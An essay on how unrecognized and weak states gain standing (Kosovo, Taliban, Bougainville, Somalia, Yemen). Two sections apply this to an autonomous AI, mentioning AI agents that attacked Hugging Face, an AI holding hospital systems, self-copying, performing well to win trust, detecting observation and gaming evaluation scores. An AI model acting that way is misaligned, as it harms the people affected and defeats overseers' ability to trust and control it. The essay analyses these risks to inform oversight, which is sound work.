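De facto states send envoys abroad, usually without diplomatic immunity. In the United States, these envoys can lawfully lobby Congress if they register with the Justice Department under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The act requires people who do political work for a foreign principal to register and disclose their contracts and payments. Its definition of a foreign government includes groups with de facto control over part of a country, and insurgents whether or not the United States recognizes them. Nagorno-Karabakh's office in Washington registered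 under this law. Registration also shows that an envoy lacks full diplomatic status, because accredited diplomats are exempt.

Bouris and Fernández-Molina studied the everyday diplomacy of representatives of Palestine and Western Sahara. They argue that this diplomacy can win social recognition where legal recognition is absent. This is plausible for officials who meet an envoy every month, but banks and courts don't have to follow those officials' practice.

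### Seats in peace talks

Peace talks give an unrecognized government its best excuse for meeting foreign officials, but the parent state strongly influences who attends. *Why the International Community Should Be More Accommodating to De Facto States* (Berg and Vits, 2019) compares three sets of talks. Transnistria had the strongest position, as it and Moldova were the two parties in the "5+2" format. Russia, Ukraine and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe mediated, while the EU and the United States observed.

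Abkhazia and South Ossetia got less from the Geneva talks that followed the 2008 war. Georgia refused to treat them as parties because it regards both as Russian-occupied land, so their representatives take part as individuals. Nagorno-Karabakh had no seat in the main talks about its future, which Armenia and Azerbaijan conducted, although its military commander had signed the 1994 ceasefire. The mediators needed his signature because his troops were doing much of the fighting, but they could negotiate the territory's status without him.

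An unrecognized entity can also refuse to take part in talks. From 2000 to 2012, Somaliland's law made it treason to attend conferences about Somalia, since attending might have suggested that Somaliland was part of Somalia. Berg and Vits find that negotiating lets a de facto state act on its own behalf, but does not necessarily bring it closer to recognition.

### Observers, athletes and telephone codes

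Multilateral meetings are riskier than private talks for a government that wants to withhold recognition. Private talks can be presented as part of a peace process, but a seat at a summit of states suggests that whoever holds it represents a state. In 2004 a meeting between the EU and the Organization of the Islamic Conference collapsed because Turkey, the host, wanted Northern Cyprus to take part.

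Organizers can often get states to attend meetings with a government they don't recognize by removing the symbols of recognition. Slovakia's president attended a 2011 summit in Warsaw with Kosovo after assurances that there would be no flags and no joint communiqué. The next year Serbia and Kosovo agreed that Kosovo would appear at regional meetings with an asterisk after its name, marking a footnote that the name did not prejudge its status. By October 2014 Kosovo's foreign minister could attend a meeting in Belgrade.

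In November 2022, the Organization of Turkic States made Northern Cyprus an observer without such a disclaimer, under the name it uses for itself. This raised its visibility, but the other members did not follow Turkey in recognizing it. In April 2025, the organization's Central Asian members joined a declaration with the EU that reaffirmed the UN resolutions against recognition. Granting observer status had let these governments please Turkey without committing to recognition, so they could still satisfy the EU.

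Sports federations and technical bodies offer de facto states access with less political difficulty. Taiwan's athletes compete at the Olympics as "Chinese Taipei", under a flag designed for the purpose. Kosovo joined the Olympic movement in 2014 and FIFA, football's governing body, in 2016. Abkhazia hosted and won a 2016 tournament for teams outside FIFA. Such victories cheer people at home, but technical membership can change their daily lives. Kosovo's telephones relied on other countries' dialling codes before the UN's telecommunications agency assigned Kosovo its own in 2016, under an arrangement Serbia had accepted.

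### What parent states and patrons can block

Kosovo's dialling code and asterisk both required Serbia's cooperation. Most parent states are less cooperative because they fear that each contact will make the next one easier. Sammut (2019), in *Clarity and consistency versus fudge and constructive ambiguity*, writes that Moldova and Georgia accepted some engagement if it had their consent, while Azerbaijan sought complete isolation. Azerbaijan published a blacklist of people who visited Nagorno-Karabakh without permission and once issued an international arrest warrant for a visitor.

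Sammut thinks deliberate vagueness makes this worse, because parent states suspect it conceals a first step toward recognition. He would replace it with published rules for humanitarian aid, human rights and peace work. The asterisk after Kosovo's name is a counterexample, because it worked by letting each side read it differently. But the two sides had negotiated that wording, whereas a parent state has nothing to rely on when a third government chooses to be vague on its own.

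Caspersen, in *Recognition, Status Quo or Reintegration*, identifies a deeper conflict over what engagement is for. Its supporters hope that contact will moderate opinion and weaken the patron and so lead to a settlement. But the parent state will accept only a settlement that returns the territory, and the de facto state accepts contact to avoid that outcome. Patrons can also obstruct engagement, and Sammut expects Russia to block any that threatens its influence or military bases.

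### Measuring how normal relations have become

Counting recognitions misses nearly all of this activity, so researchers have tried to grade it. *Forms of Normalisation in the Quest for De Facto Statehood* (Berg and Toomla, 2009) proposed an index of normalisation with four grades: negation, boycott, toleration and quasi-recognition. It assessed political, economic and public life separately for Kosovo, Taiwan, Northern Cyprus, Abkhazia, Transnistria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Somaliland.

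Keeping the three spheres separate is the most useful part of the design, because a single average could make Transnistria and Abkhazia look alike. Transnistria now sells most of its exports to the EU although no UN member recognizes it, while Abkhazia is recognized by Russia and a few others but has hardly any access to European markets.

*Charting informal engagement between de facto states* (Toomla, 2016) uses a simpler measure, the number of foreign representations below embassy level that an entity hosts. Anyone can check this count, but it gives an office with hundreds of staff the same weight as one with two.

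Payler's *Beyond Recognition* combines several indicators to estimate the external legitimacy of 31 de facto states, and finds large differences, including changes within the same entity over time. Great-power support, regime type and membership of international organizations were among the factors that mattered. Some of these are hard to separate from legitimacy itself, since an organization that admits an entity has already treated it as legitimate to some degree.

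### What leaked American cables reveal

In 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of American diplomatic cables, which let scholars study what officials did in private as well as what governments were willing to admit in public. *Scrutinizing a Policy of “Engagement Without Recognition”* (Berg and Pegg, 2018) uses cables from 2003 to 2010 to examine when, why and how the United States dealt with Abkhazia, Nagorno-Karabakh, Northern Cyprus, Somaliland and Transnistria.

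One argument for engaging with unrecognized governments is that it gives the United States influence over conflicts that affect its interests. On this view, engagement should work best where an entity helps peace and stability, or where strategic needs outweigh the usual reluctance to deal with an unrecognized government. American policy toward Somaliland fits this reasoning. In September 2010, when Islamist fighters held much of southern Somalia, the State Department announced that it would work more with Somaliland and Puntland while continuing to support Somalia's government.

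The cables also show that contact could be routine. Ker-Lindsay cites an earlier study of them by Pegg and Berg as part of his evidence that foreign officials met unrecognized authorities, sometimes regularly, to discuss terrorism and organized crime. He also cites it for the habit of putting Turkish Cypriot titles in quotation marks. The cables are unusually candid, but they come from one very powerful government. A small state with more to fear from an angry parent state may have been far more cautious.

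### Recognition among the unrecognized

De facto states can also recognize each other. In June 2006 the leaders of Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria met in Sukhumi, the Abkhaz capital, and founded the Community for Democracy and Rights of Nations. Nagorno-Karabakh, whose officials had taken part in earlier meetings, was associated with the group. The members promised to support one another and later agreed to let each other's citizens travel without visas.

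The promises had little effect in war. In August 2008, while Russia and Georgia fought over South Ossetia, Abkhaz forces attacked Georgian positions in the Kodori valley, but they had Russian help and took land that Abkhazia claimed. Transnistria broke off contacts with Moldova in sympathy. When Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, no other member sent troops. The visa agreement also had little effect, because a Transnistrian visiting Abkhazia has to cross recognized states, whose border guards require a different passport.

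The foreign ministers of Somaliland and Taiwan signed an agreement in February 2020, and that summer and autumn each side opened a representative office in the other's capital without formally recognizing the other. Somaliland has received scholarships and help with health care and farming. Taiwan gained a diplomatic presence in Africa, where only Eswatini recognizes it, through an office whose name includes the word "Taiwan".

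*Recognition By Exclusion* (Benedict, 2026) presents the relationship between Taiwan and Somaliland as a new model of sovereignty in which two excluded governments validate each other. But the practical benefits come mainly from Taiwan's wealth, and would be much the same if Taiwan called them foreign aid. The relationship has also hurt Taiwan's dealings with Somalia, which stopped accepting Taiwanese passports in April 2025, citing the 1971 UN resolution on China's seat.

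A tie between unrecognized governments is useful when one has something the other lacks. Taiwan has money and technical skill. South Ossetia had a bank with access to Russia, which is why its recognition of Donetsk and Luhansk mattered to their trade. The four post-Soviet territories mostly lacked the same things, which only their patrons could supply.

### Bargaining with an AI

Officials could negotiate with an autonomous AI without granting it any status. Police negotiate with hostage-takers on this basis, and the 1949 Geneva Conventions provide that applying their rules on internal conflicts does not change the legal status of the parties. On Ker-Lindsay's reasoning, such talks could not accidentally amount to recognition. Other governments might still protest if they suspected that the talks were leading to a patron state protecting the AI.

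The AI would have more trouble than a rebel group proving who spoke for it. Negotiators can test a rebel envoy's authority within days by seeing whether the fighters stop shooting. An AI could sign messages with a cryptographic key, but the signature would prove only that the sender had the key. The sender could be a thief or another copy of the system that had begun to pursue different aims. Any negotiator would have faced this problem with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. One agent coordinated many others, but nothing suggests that it could have called off all 700.

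Hostage negotiators cope with distrust by trading in small steps, such as food for the release of one captive. The same method could work with an AI where officials could check each step, such as the return of control over a hospital's computers one department at a time. The method would fail if the AI promised not to make more copies of itself, because officials could not search every machine in the world.

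An AI might also hire people to argue its case in public, as de facto states do. American lobbying law would probably not require them to register as working for it, because the law defines a foreign principal as a government, political party, person or organization. Legislators could then hear from an AI's representatives without knowing it. Congress could easily close this gap in advance.

Recognition by other AI systems would carry no weight with a foreign ministry. If the systems were copies of one model, their judgments would not be independent of each other. Their recognition could matter in practice if they controlled something the AI needed, for example if a bank's payment software accepted its instructions or a cloud company's software gave it an account. That access would be more useful to the AI than formal declarations of recognition from many other systems. But the bank and the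 cloud company could withdraw it as soon as their staff noticed, provided they still controlled their own software.

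## Two routes to recognition: meeting standards and holding control

Governments can use offices, envoys and carefully worded meetings to put off deciding whether to recognize an authority. Some authorities try to force the decision. Kosovo's leaders spent years working through a list of standards that the UN had set. The Taliban met almost none of the conditions that foreign governments set, but they hold Afghanistan so firmly that those governments have nobody else there to deal with.

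### Statehood in stages

Earned sovereignty is statehood that a region gains step by step, on condition that it governs itself acceptably. Williams, an American law professor, describes it as a conditional handover of powers from a state to a region under international supervision, and traces it to the peace agreements for Northern Ireland and Bougainville, among others. Williams and Jannotti Pecci (2004), in *Earned Sovereignty*, identify three core stages:

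1. **Shared sovereignty.** The region and its parent state each exercise some powers of government. An international body can take the parent state's place.
2. **Institution building.** The region sets up the courts, police and ministries it would need to govern alone, usually with foreign help.
3. **Decision on final status.** A referendum, negotiations or both settle whether the region becomes independent.

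A settlement may also transfer powers on a timetable, make each transfer depend on meeting standards, or limit what the new state can do after independence.

This arrangement can end a war because neither side has to give up its main claim at the start. But each side may sign because it expects to win at the last stage, which leaves the hardest dispute unresolved until then.

Williams counts Montenegro and East Timor as successes. In both cases, the parent state had accepted the result before the new state joined the UN. Serbia accepted Montenegro's 2006 referendum, in which 55.5 percent voted for independence, above the agreed threshold of 55 percent. Indonesia gave up its claim to East Timor in 1999, after a referendum there and under heavy foreign pressure.

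Western Sahara, which *Earned Sovereignty* also discusses, has moved away from independence. In an October 2025 resolution, the UN Security Council called Morocco's autonomy plan a serious and credible basis for negotiations, according to the University of Tartu's *Overview of 2025* (2026). The United States, France and Britain backed the resolution.

### Kosovo's eight standards

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a large Albanian majority. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia, the federation that included Serbia, for 78 days to stop Yugoslav forces' campaign against Kosovo's Albanians. The Security Council then put the province under UN administration. Its resolution reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity and left Kosovo's final status for later.

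In 2002 the head of the UN mission, Michael Steiner, announced a policy of "standards before status". Kosovo would have to make progress in eight areas before anyone discussed independence:

- democratic institutions that worked
- the rule of law
- freedom of movement
- the return of displaced people and the rights of minorities
- the economy
- property rights
- dialogue with the Serbian government
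- the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency force made up largely of former guerrillas, which had to obey the law and admit minorities

Kosovo's leaders could not meet all of these standards alone. The standard on dialogue required cooperation from Serbia, which had little reason to help Kosovo qualify for independence. The economic standard required investors, who were reluctant to put money into a place whose legal status was unsettled. Kosovo therefore needed a decision on its status to meet the economic standard, which was itself a condition for that decision.

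On 17 March 2004, after media reports that Serbs had chased Albanian boys into a river, Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and other minorities across Kosovo. Investigators found no evidence that this had happened. Nineteen people died in two days of riots, about 4,100 fled their homes, and rioters burned hundreds of houses and around thirty Orthodox churches and monasteries.

Kosovo had failed the standard on minority rights, and a strict reading of the policy would have delayed talks on its status. The riots instead hastened them by convincing Western governments that making Kosovo wait was dangerous. Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat, reported to the UN secretary-general that summer that "standards before status" had lost credibility. In a second report, in October 2005, he found that progress had been uneven and that the rule of law and the position of minorities were still weak. He recommended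 starting status talks anyway because he did not expect a better moment.

Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, led the talks. Serbia offered wide autonomy, but Kosovo's Albanian leaders would accept only independence. In March 2007 Ahtisaari proposed independence under international supervision. Under his plan, Serb-majority municipalities would largely run their own affairs, Kosovo could not join another country, and a foreign representative could annul laws and dismiss officials.

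Russia would not let the Security Council approve Ahtisaari's plan. Kosovo declared independence anyway on 17 February 2008 and promised to carry out the plan's terms. The United States, Britain and France recognized it the next day. International supervision ended in 2012.

Serbia persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was lawful. In July 2010 the court advised, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not violated international law, because no general rule prohibits declarations of independence. The judges did not decide whether Kosovo was a state or whether it had a right to secede. Their opinion helped other separatists less than many of them claimed, since no one is obliged to recognize a territory's independence just because declaring it was lawful.

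Sixty-nine UN members had recognized Kosovo by then, and more than a hundred have done so in total. The current number is disputed because Serbia claims that over two dozen governments have withdrawn their recognition, and Kosovo denies many of these withdrawals. Countries continue to recognize Kosovo, including Kenya and Syria in 2025. The prospect of Russian and Chinese vetoes keeps Kosovo out of the UN.

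### Standards or great powers

In *Friends in High Places* (2011), the political scientist Bridget Coggins argues that international politics decides which secessionist movements become states. She objects that existing explanations looked only at conditions inside the territory. In *Power Politics and State Formation in the Twentieth Century* (2014), she tests her argument with a new dataset and case studies.

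The main finding, according to a summary from USC, is that new states emerge, with few exceptions, when the great powers agree that recognition is appropriate. When they disagree, the status quo usually remains. Leaders have reasons to coordinate, because a government that recognizes a new state alone enters a dispute with the parent state. Once enough powerful governments have recognized the new state, others can follow at less risk.

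Kosovo's record fits this account better than it fits the theory of earned sovereignty. Status talks began although Kosovo had not met the standards, and three great powers recognized it within a day of its declaration. Russia and China refused, and Kosovo ended up with wide recognition but no UN seat. Somaliland has held competitive elections for two decades, but Israel is the only UN member that recognizes it.

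The standards still had some influence. They kept the treatment of Serbs on the agenda, and Ahtisaari turned many of the same concerns into binding terms. They also helped Western governments argue that Kosovo was a special case, after years of UN administration that no other breakaway region had gone through.

Great powers seldom back a movement that has no chance of governing, so their influence is hard to measure separately from other factors. The parent state's consent also complicates the measurement. When Serbia accepted Montenegro's independence, the great powers had nothing to disagree about. A region may not need powerful backers if its parent state agrees to its departure, but few parent states agree without pressure.

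### Bougainville's unfinished path

Bougainville, a group of islands in Papua New Guinea with about 300,000 people, followed the three stages more closely than Kosovo did. Disputes over the Panguna copper mine helped start a war that killed up to 15,000 people between 1988 and 1998. A 2001 peace agreement promised autonomy and a later referendum. Bougainville got its own constitution, president and parliament in 2005, and in 2019, 97.7 percent of voters chose independence.

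The agreement gave the final decision to Papua New Guinea's parliament, which refused to ratify the referendum result on 2 December 2026 by 81 votes to 25 (Hürriyet Daily News' *PNG rejects independence for Bougainville region* (2026)). Ratification required a three-quarters majority (Infobae's *Aunque obtuvo más del 97% en un plebiscito, Papúa Nueva Guinea rechaza* (2026)). Few observers had expected the motion to pass, because the government feared encouraging other restive regions and losing access to Bougainville's minerals.

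Coggins (2017), in *How Do States Respond to Secession?*, observes that countries whose constitutions clearly allow independence tend to require a high level of popular support for it. Bougainville's voters would have met almost any such threshold, but the decision belonged to a parliament in which Bougainville held only a few seats.

Prime Minister James Marape then proposed 15 more years of self-government before another vote, arguing that economic independence has to come first. Sözcü's *Halkın yüzde 97'si ülke kurmak için referandumda 'evet' demişti* reports that under his plan Bougainville would finance 25 percent of its own budget by 2031, 50 percent by 2036 and 75 percent by 2041. Bougainville raises only 5.5 percent of its 2026 budget itself, according to Joku's *Bougainville Independence From PNG Could Change Geopolitical Landscape*.

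Bougainville has a serious revenue problem, and these targets would be hard to reach without reopening the Panguna mine. But several recognized Pacific states also rely on foreign grants for a large part of their budgets. Papua New Guinea's parliament would judge whether Bougainville passed the test, and Papua New Guinea would lose territory and copper if it did.

In March 2025, Bougainville's government announced that it would declare independence unilaterally on 1 September 2027 (FBC News, *Top Pacific diplomats to talk on Bougainville independence*). By late 2026, its leaders were aiming for self-government in 2027 and full independence by 2030. Preparations for self-government are due to finish by 30 June 2027 (Islands Business, *ABG sets June 2027 deadline for self-government preparations*, 2026).

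After the vote, President Ishmael Toroama said parliament's decision was not the final answer and that he would continue within the existing legal framework (PINA's *President Toroama vows to pursue Bougainvillle independence after PNG Parliament vote* (2026)). That makes a unilateral declaration less likely for now. If Bougainville made one, it would be seeking recognition against its parent state's wishes. The Melanesian Spearhead Group, one of the regional organizations it hopes to join, has said it follows Papua New Guinea's lead.

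### The Tinoco award

Bougainville wants other governments to recognize a new state, whereas a ruler who seizes an existing country needs them to recognize only a new government, because the state itself continues. Many governments avoid formally recognizing new governments. Britain announced in 1980 that it would formally recognize only states, and would leave others to infer its view of a new regime from its dealings with that regime.

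The best-known ruling on governments that hold control without recognition concerned Costa Rica. In January 1917 the secretary of war, Federico Tinoco, overthrew the president. He held an election, won it by about 61,000 votes to 259, and ruled under a new constitution until August 1919. The restored government later passed a law cancelling his contracts.

Britain objected on behalf of two British companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in banknotes that Tinoco's government had issued, and an oil company owned a concession from the same government. Britain and Costa Rica gave the dispute to William Howard Taft, the chief justice of the United States, who decided it in *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

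Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had never led a real government, because he took power illegally and the United States, Britain, France and Italy had refused to recognize him. Taft rejected this. He asked whether people in the country accepted the government's control and whether any rival claimed to govern in its place. Tinoco's courts and congress had worked for two years with no rival on Costa Rican soil, so he had led a real government, and his acts could bind later governments.

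Taft accepted that when foreign governments refuse to recognize a ruler because they doubt that he controls the country, their refusal is evidence that he does not. But the United States had refused because it objected to how Tinoco took power, so its refusal was weak evidence about his control. Twenty other governments had recognized him. Taft also held that Britain could rely on Tinoco's acts even though it had never recognized him.

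Britain won this argument but lost both claims. A digest of the case in Probe International's *Odious Debts* describes the bank's transactions as full of irregularities. The bank had supplied money while Tinoco's rule was collapsing, and it should have known that he and his brother would use it for themselves. The oil concession failed because it broke Tinoco's own constitution. Under Taft's ruling, a ruler's control can create obligations that outlast him, but anyone who deals with him has to check what the money is for and whether he is following his own laws.

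### The Taliban since 2021

The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021 and soon met Taft's test in most of the country. Foreign governments have refused recognition mainly over the treatment of women, the lack of other groups in the government, and earlier Taliban promises about terrorism. On Taft's reasoning, their refusal is weak evidence about who controls Afghanistan.

Non-recognition has still been expensive for the Taliban. The United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank kept in New York. In 2022 it moved half to a fund in Switzerland that the Taliban do not control. Relatives of people killed on 11 September 2001 claimed the other half to satisfy court judgments against the Taliban. A New York judge ruled against the relatives in 2023, partly because using the central bank's money to pay the Taliban's debts would have meant treating the Taliban as Afghanistan's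 government. Non-recognition therefore also helped protect the money from the Taliban's creditors.

The Taliban also failed to get Afghanistan's UN seat. They named an ambassador in September 2021, but the UN's credentials committee has repeatedly put off a decision, so a diplomat from the fallen republic continued to represent the country. The Taliban had the same problem in the late 1990s, when they held most of Afghanistan but only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognized them.

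Ordinary diplomacy recovered faster. China sent a new ambassador to Kabul in September 2023, and four months later Xi Jinping accepted the credentials of a Taliban ambassador. The United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan accepted Taliban ambassadors later in 2024. An ambassador represents a state, and China had recognized the Afghan state for decades, so exchanging ambassadors without recognizing the Taliban was easier than a similar exchange with a breakaway region would have been.

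Russia removed the Taliban from its list of terrorist organizations in April 2025 and recognized their government that July. Bisset reports in *Russia becomes first country to recognize the Taliban government* that Russia hoped for cooperation on trade and counterterrorism. An attack claimed by Islamic State had killed at least 143 people in Moscow in 2024. American officials blamed the group's Afghan branch, an enemy of the Taliban.

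Russia was the only government to have recognized the Taliban by November 2026, according to IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia, over inclusivity* (2026), although Belarus sent an ambassador that month. Most governments have found that they can pursue their aims without recognizing the Taliban.

| Government | What it gave the Taliban | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
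| Russia | Recognition | Help against Islamic State, and trade |
| China | An exchange of ambassadors | Minerals and other resources |
| India | A full embassy in place of a technical mission | An Afghanistan that does not shelter militants |
| Central Asian states | Visits and, from Uzbekistan, an ambassador | Trade routes to the sea |
| Germany and other EU members | Talks in Brussels in June 2026 | The return of rejected asylum-seekers |

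Germany has achieved the most concrete result. Hürriyet Daily News' *Five years on, Taliban broadens diplomatic ties* reports that Germany deported 31 Afghan men in July 2026, including the first without a criminal record since the Taliban took over. Chinese companies have moved into Afghan mining, but Khaleej Times' *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban builds diplomacy despite lack of recognition* (2026) reports that foreign investment is scarce, partly because investors are wary of a government that few states recognize.

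A Pakistani diplomat quoted in The Week's *Normalising relations with the Taliban in Afghanistan* explained India's change of policy by calling the Taliban "the only game in Kabul". India, Iran and Russia supported armed opponents of the Taliban in the 1990s, but almost no armed opposition remains today.

Control has not made the Taliban safe from their neighbours. Pakistan agreed in 2025 to exchange ambassadors with them, but in February 2026 it bombed Kabul, accusing the Taliban of sheltering militants who attack Pakistan. China had to mediate, according to Infobae's *El conflicto con Pakistán empaña un año de consolidación internacional del régimen* (2026).

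### What conditions on women's rights achieved

Western governments have told the Taliban since 2021 that better relations depend on the rights of women and girls, but the Taliban have tightened their restrictions. They kept girls out of secondary school, closed universities to women in December 2022, and since September 2025 have barred the UN's female Afghan staff from UN premises. Between July and September 2026, the UN verified the arrest or detention of at least 52 women and one girl in Kabul and Herat, some of them for wearing makeup.

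The conditions failed partly because governments did not apply them together. Russia gave full recognition without any change in the Taliban's policy on schools. European governments kept their conditions for recognition but still negotiated on deportations, so the Taliban could get the meetings they wanted by offering cooperation on deportations instead. Taliban leaders may also value the restrictions more than anything foreign governments could offer.

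In her Arab News column *How the world should approach Taliban ties* (2026), Dalia Al-Aqidi argues that governments should withhold recognition until independent monitors confirm that girls are back in classrooms. Five years of refusal give little reason to expect this to reopen schools to girls. But recognizing the Taliban now would give up one of the few things they still want from Western governments, and Russia's recognition brought no improvement either. Withholding recognition is easier to defend as a refusal to reward the Taliban than as a way to change their behavior.

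### An AI on either route

Developers and governments could treat an AI system somewhat as the UN treated Kosovo. They would share control at first, let the system do limited work under supervision, and give it more freedom when it met agreed standards. This is a sensible way to extend trust, and employers already use it with new employees.

But an AI may perform well to gain trust. Kosovo's leaders also had a reason to look good for inspectors, but they could not hide burned churches or make thousands of displaced Serbs feel safe enough to return. An AI's conduct during a test may reveal much less about what it would do later, especially if it can tell when people are watching or if, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it tries to get around the scoring. Besides a record of good results, an evaluator would need evidence that is hard to fake, such as an understanding of how the system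 reaches its decisions.

An AI's good record would also apply only to the system that earned it. Developers often retrain and replace AI models, and a new version might behave differently. Elections changed Kosovo's government too, but the courts, laws and foreign supervisors stayed in place.

Kosovo and Bougainville also show that those who decide whether a candidate meets the standards can be as large a problem as the candidate. After the 2004 riots, diplomats relaxed their conditions because they feared the consequences of keeping Kosovo waiting. A company might relax its conditions for an AI system if customers were demanding a more independent one, or if refusing seemed likely to provoke the system. Bougainville faces the opposite danger because the government judging it has something to lose if Bougainville passes. A government that profited from a supervised AI could keep adding tests,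 and an AI that planned ahead might conclude that good conduct would never bring it more freedom.

Ahtisaari's plan partly addressed the problem of mistaken trust by letting supervisors overrule Kosovo's government after independence. Similar powers over an AI would be useful only while people could still enforce them. The last stage of earned sovereignty normally ends supervision, so the designers of a staged programme for an AI would have to decide whether supervision should ever end.

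The Taliban's experience suggests what might happen if an AI could not be removed. Each government would probably deal with it for its own reasons, perhaps to get help against hackers or to regain control of a hospital system. Any demands they made that the AI change its aims would weaken as soon as one government made a separate deal. Governments would find it easier to agree on common conditions before such a system existed than afterwards.

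Taft's award would matter most for an AI inside a ministry. The state would stay the same whoever made the ministry's decisions, so a later government might have to honour contracts that officials had signed on the AI's advice. The Royal Bank's defeat suggests that a supplier would have a much weaker claim if it knew that the officials had lost control and that the money served the AI rather than the state.

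## Power inside weak but recognized states

The Taliban control Afghanistan but cannot get its UN seat. Yemen's government holds its country's UN seat but not the capital, Sanaa, which the Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran, have held since 2014. That makes Yemen a quasi-state, with legal standing but little actual control.

An armed organization can also use a weak state without replacing it. Hezbollah, a hybrid actor with a party and an army, did so in Lebanon for decades, and no government there could make it disarm.

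### Why weak states survive

Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg distinguished legal statehood from actual control, and Jackson later built a wider theory on the distinction. In his 1987 article *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory*, he wrote that decolonization had produced many states that were "independent largely by international courtesy".

Jackson (1990) distinguishes two kinds of sovereignty. Negative sovereignty is a state's right to be free of outside interference, which other states can grant by agreeing to respect it. Positive sovereignty is a government's ability to provide public goods for its citizens, which no foreign government can grant. Former colonies received negative sovereignty at independence, but most lacked positive sovereignty.

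In earlier centuries, a ruler who could not defend his land often lost it to one who could. After 1945, governments increasingly treated existing borders as fixed, and in 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a colony's lack of preparation was no excuse for delaying its independence. A country could now remain a recognized state even if its government had no working army or tax office.

Jackson's book *Quasi-States* describes sovereignty as absolute, meaning that a state either has it or lacks it. Other governments therefore cannot demote a collapsed state. They would have to stop treating it as a state altogether, and neighbours with weak governments have reason to fear that precedent.

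### Somalia's empty seat

Somalia was a severe test of this theory. It remained a UN member after Siad Barre's regime fell in January 1991, even though it had no government that other states generally accepted until 2000. That year, a conference in Djibouti chose a transitional government, which soon took up Somalia's UN seat although it controlled only part of Mogadishu.

Somalia's Transitional Federal Government, formed in Kenya in 2004, was so weak that it governed from the provincial town of Baidoa. In 2006 the Islamic Courts Union, an alliance of local courts and militias, captured Mogadishu and brought more order than the city had known for years. No state recognized the Courts. The government in Baidoa was recognized, so it had the right to invite foreign troops, and that December Ethiopia's army drove the Courts out at the government's request.

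In 2008 the Security Council allowed foreign navies to chase pirates into Somali waters, provided the same transitional government agreed. That government could not have stopped the pirates or the navies, but its consent gave the operation a firmer legal basis.

Somalia could also sell rights that only a state can grant. In 2018 it licensed Chinese boats to fish for tuna off its coast. Loans took longer, because lenders first had to agree on who spoke for the country. The IMF resumed relations with Somalia's government in 2013, after a 22-year break. A debt-relief programme that ended in December 2023 saved the country about $4.5 billion.

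The UN General Assembly repeatedly let Somalia keep its vote despite unpaid dues. Its members also elected Somalia to the Security Council for 2025 and 2026, so Somalia had a seat when Israel recognized Somaliland. Somaliland had governed itself for most of the period when Somalia had no effective government, but it could not apply for debt relief or a Council seat.

### Yemen's government against the Houthis

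In early 2015 the Houthis arrested Yemen's president, Abd-Rabbu Mansour Hadi, and forced him to resign. He escaped to Aden, withdrew his resignation and asked the Gulf states for military help. Two days later, Saudi Arabia and its allies began bombing the Houthis. Some lawyers doubt that Hadi could validly invite the intervention, because he had resigned, his term had arguably expired and he had lost the capital. The Security Council still backed him as the legitimate president and imposed an arms embargo on the Houthis.

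Recognition also helped Hadi's side in the struggle over money. In 2016 he moved the central bank's headquarters from Sanaa to Aden, and foreign institutions dealt with the bank there. When the IMF distributed new reserves to its members in 2021, the Aden bank received Yemen's share, about $665 million. The government could also lawfully sell Yemen's oil, and buyers accepted its contracts. But in late 2022 Houthi drones attacked the export terminals, which kept tankers from loading and stopped nearly all shipments.

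Yemen's war resumed in the summer of 2026 after a four-year truce, and the government has been losing. The Houthis have taken the whole Red Sea coast, besieged the city of Taiz and come within a few dozen kilometres of Aden, according to The Irish Times' *How Iran-backed Houthis upset odds to gain upper hand in Yemen war* (2026). Government forces have broken up into a coalition of warlords. The Straits Times' *Untangling Yemen's complex civil war* reports that many of the government's leaders have spent long periods working from Saudi Arabia.

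The government has also lost some control over the war because it depends on Saudi Arabia. On 15 November the Saudi-led coalition announced that it was pulling troops back from the Red Sea front to protect Aden. A youth leader from a tribe fighting on that front said the order was "imposed on us without our knowledge or consultation", and The Irish Times reports that Yemeni and Saudi officers argued over it. A Yemeni military spokesman said only that "our commanders" had made the decision.

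Three days later, Yemen's ruling council issued a law that classifies the Houthis as terrorists and makes supplying them with weapons punishable by death, according to Anews' *Yemen classifies Houthis ‘terrorist organization’ under new law* (2026). The council cannot arrest anyone in Sanaa, but the law may still be useful abroad because it gives banks and foreign police another reason to refuse dealings with the Houthis. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Yemen Mobilizes International Support to Confront the Houthi Aggression* (2026) reports that in October the government asked the UN to move from political support to practical measures, which suggests it knows how little sympathy alone can do.

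An opinion article in Common Dreams, *The Urgency of Recognizing the Ansar Allah Government in Yemen* (2026), argues that governments should recognize the Houthis (Ansar Allah) as a transitional government because they are Yemen's actual rulers. Chief Justice Taft's reasoning in the Tinoco case only partly supports this, because the Houthis are still fighting a rival government inside Yemen. Besides acknowledging Houthi control, recognition would change the war by letting them claim Yemen's reserves and invite Iranian troops.

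### A European standard

Jackson's critics object that he measures African and Asian states against an idealized European one. Siba Grovogui argued in *Regimes of Sovereignty* (2002) that Belgium and Switzerland also owed their independence partly to the restraint of stronger powers, yet they are not called quasi-states. Clans or chiefs may also provide a poor country's courts and policing, as they largely did in Somaliland, and a test that counts only what the central government provides will miss these services.

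This is a strong objection to judging states by their public services. Lambach, Johais and Bayer (2020), in *Militarization, factionalism and political transitions*, also reject that measure, partly because it often assumes a state like those in rich Western countries. They ask instead whether a state can make binding rules, control the means of violence and collect taxes. They consider a state collapsed if it has no meaningful capacity in any of the three for at least six months, and they count 15 such cases between 1960 and 2007.

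Lambach and colleagues take their definition from the German sociologist Max Weber, so it is also European in origin. But it doesn't measure a state's strength by counting the services available, which they point out makes the state look stronger than it is where other organizations supply public goods. This matters in Lebanon, where a working clinic in the south might belong to Hezbollah.

### How Hezbollah used the Lebanese state

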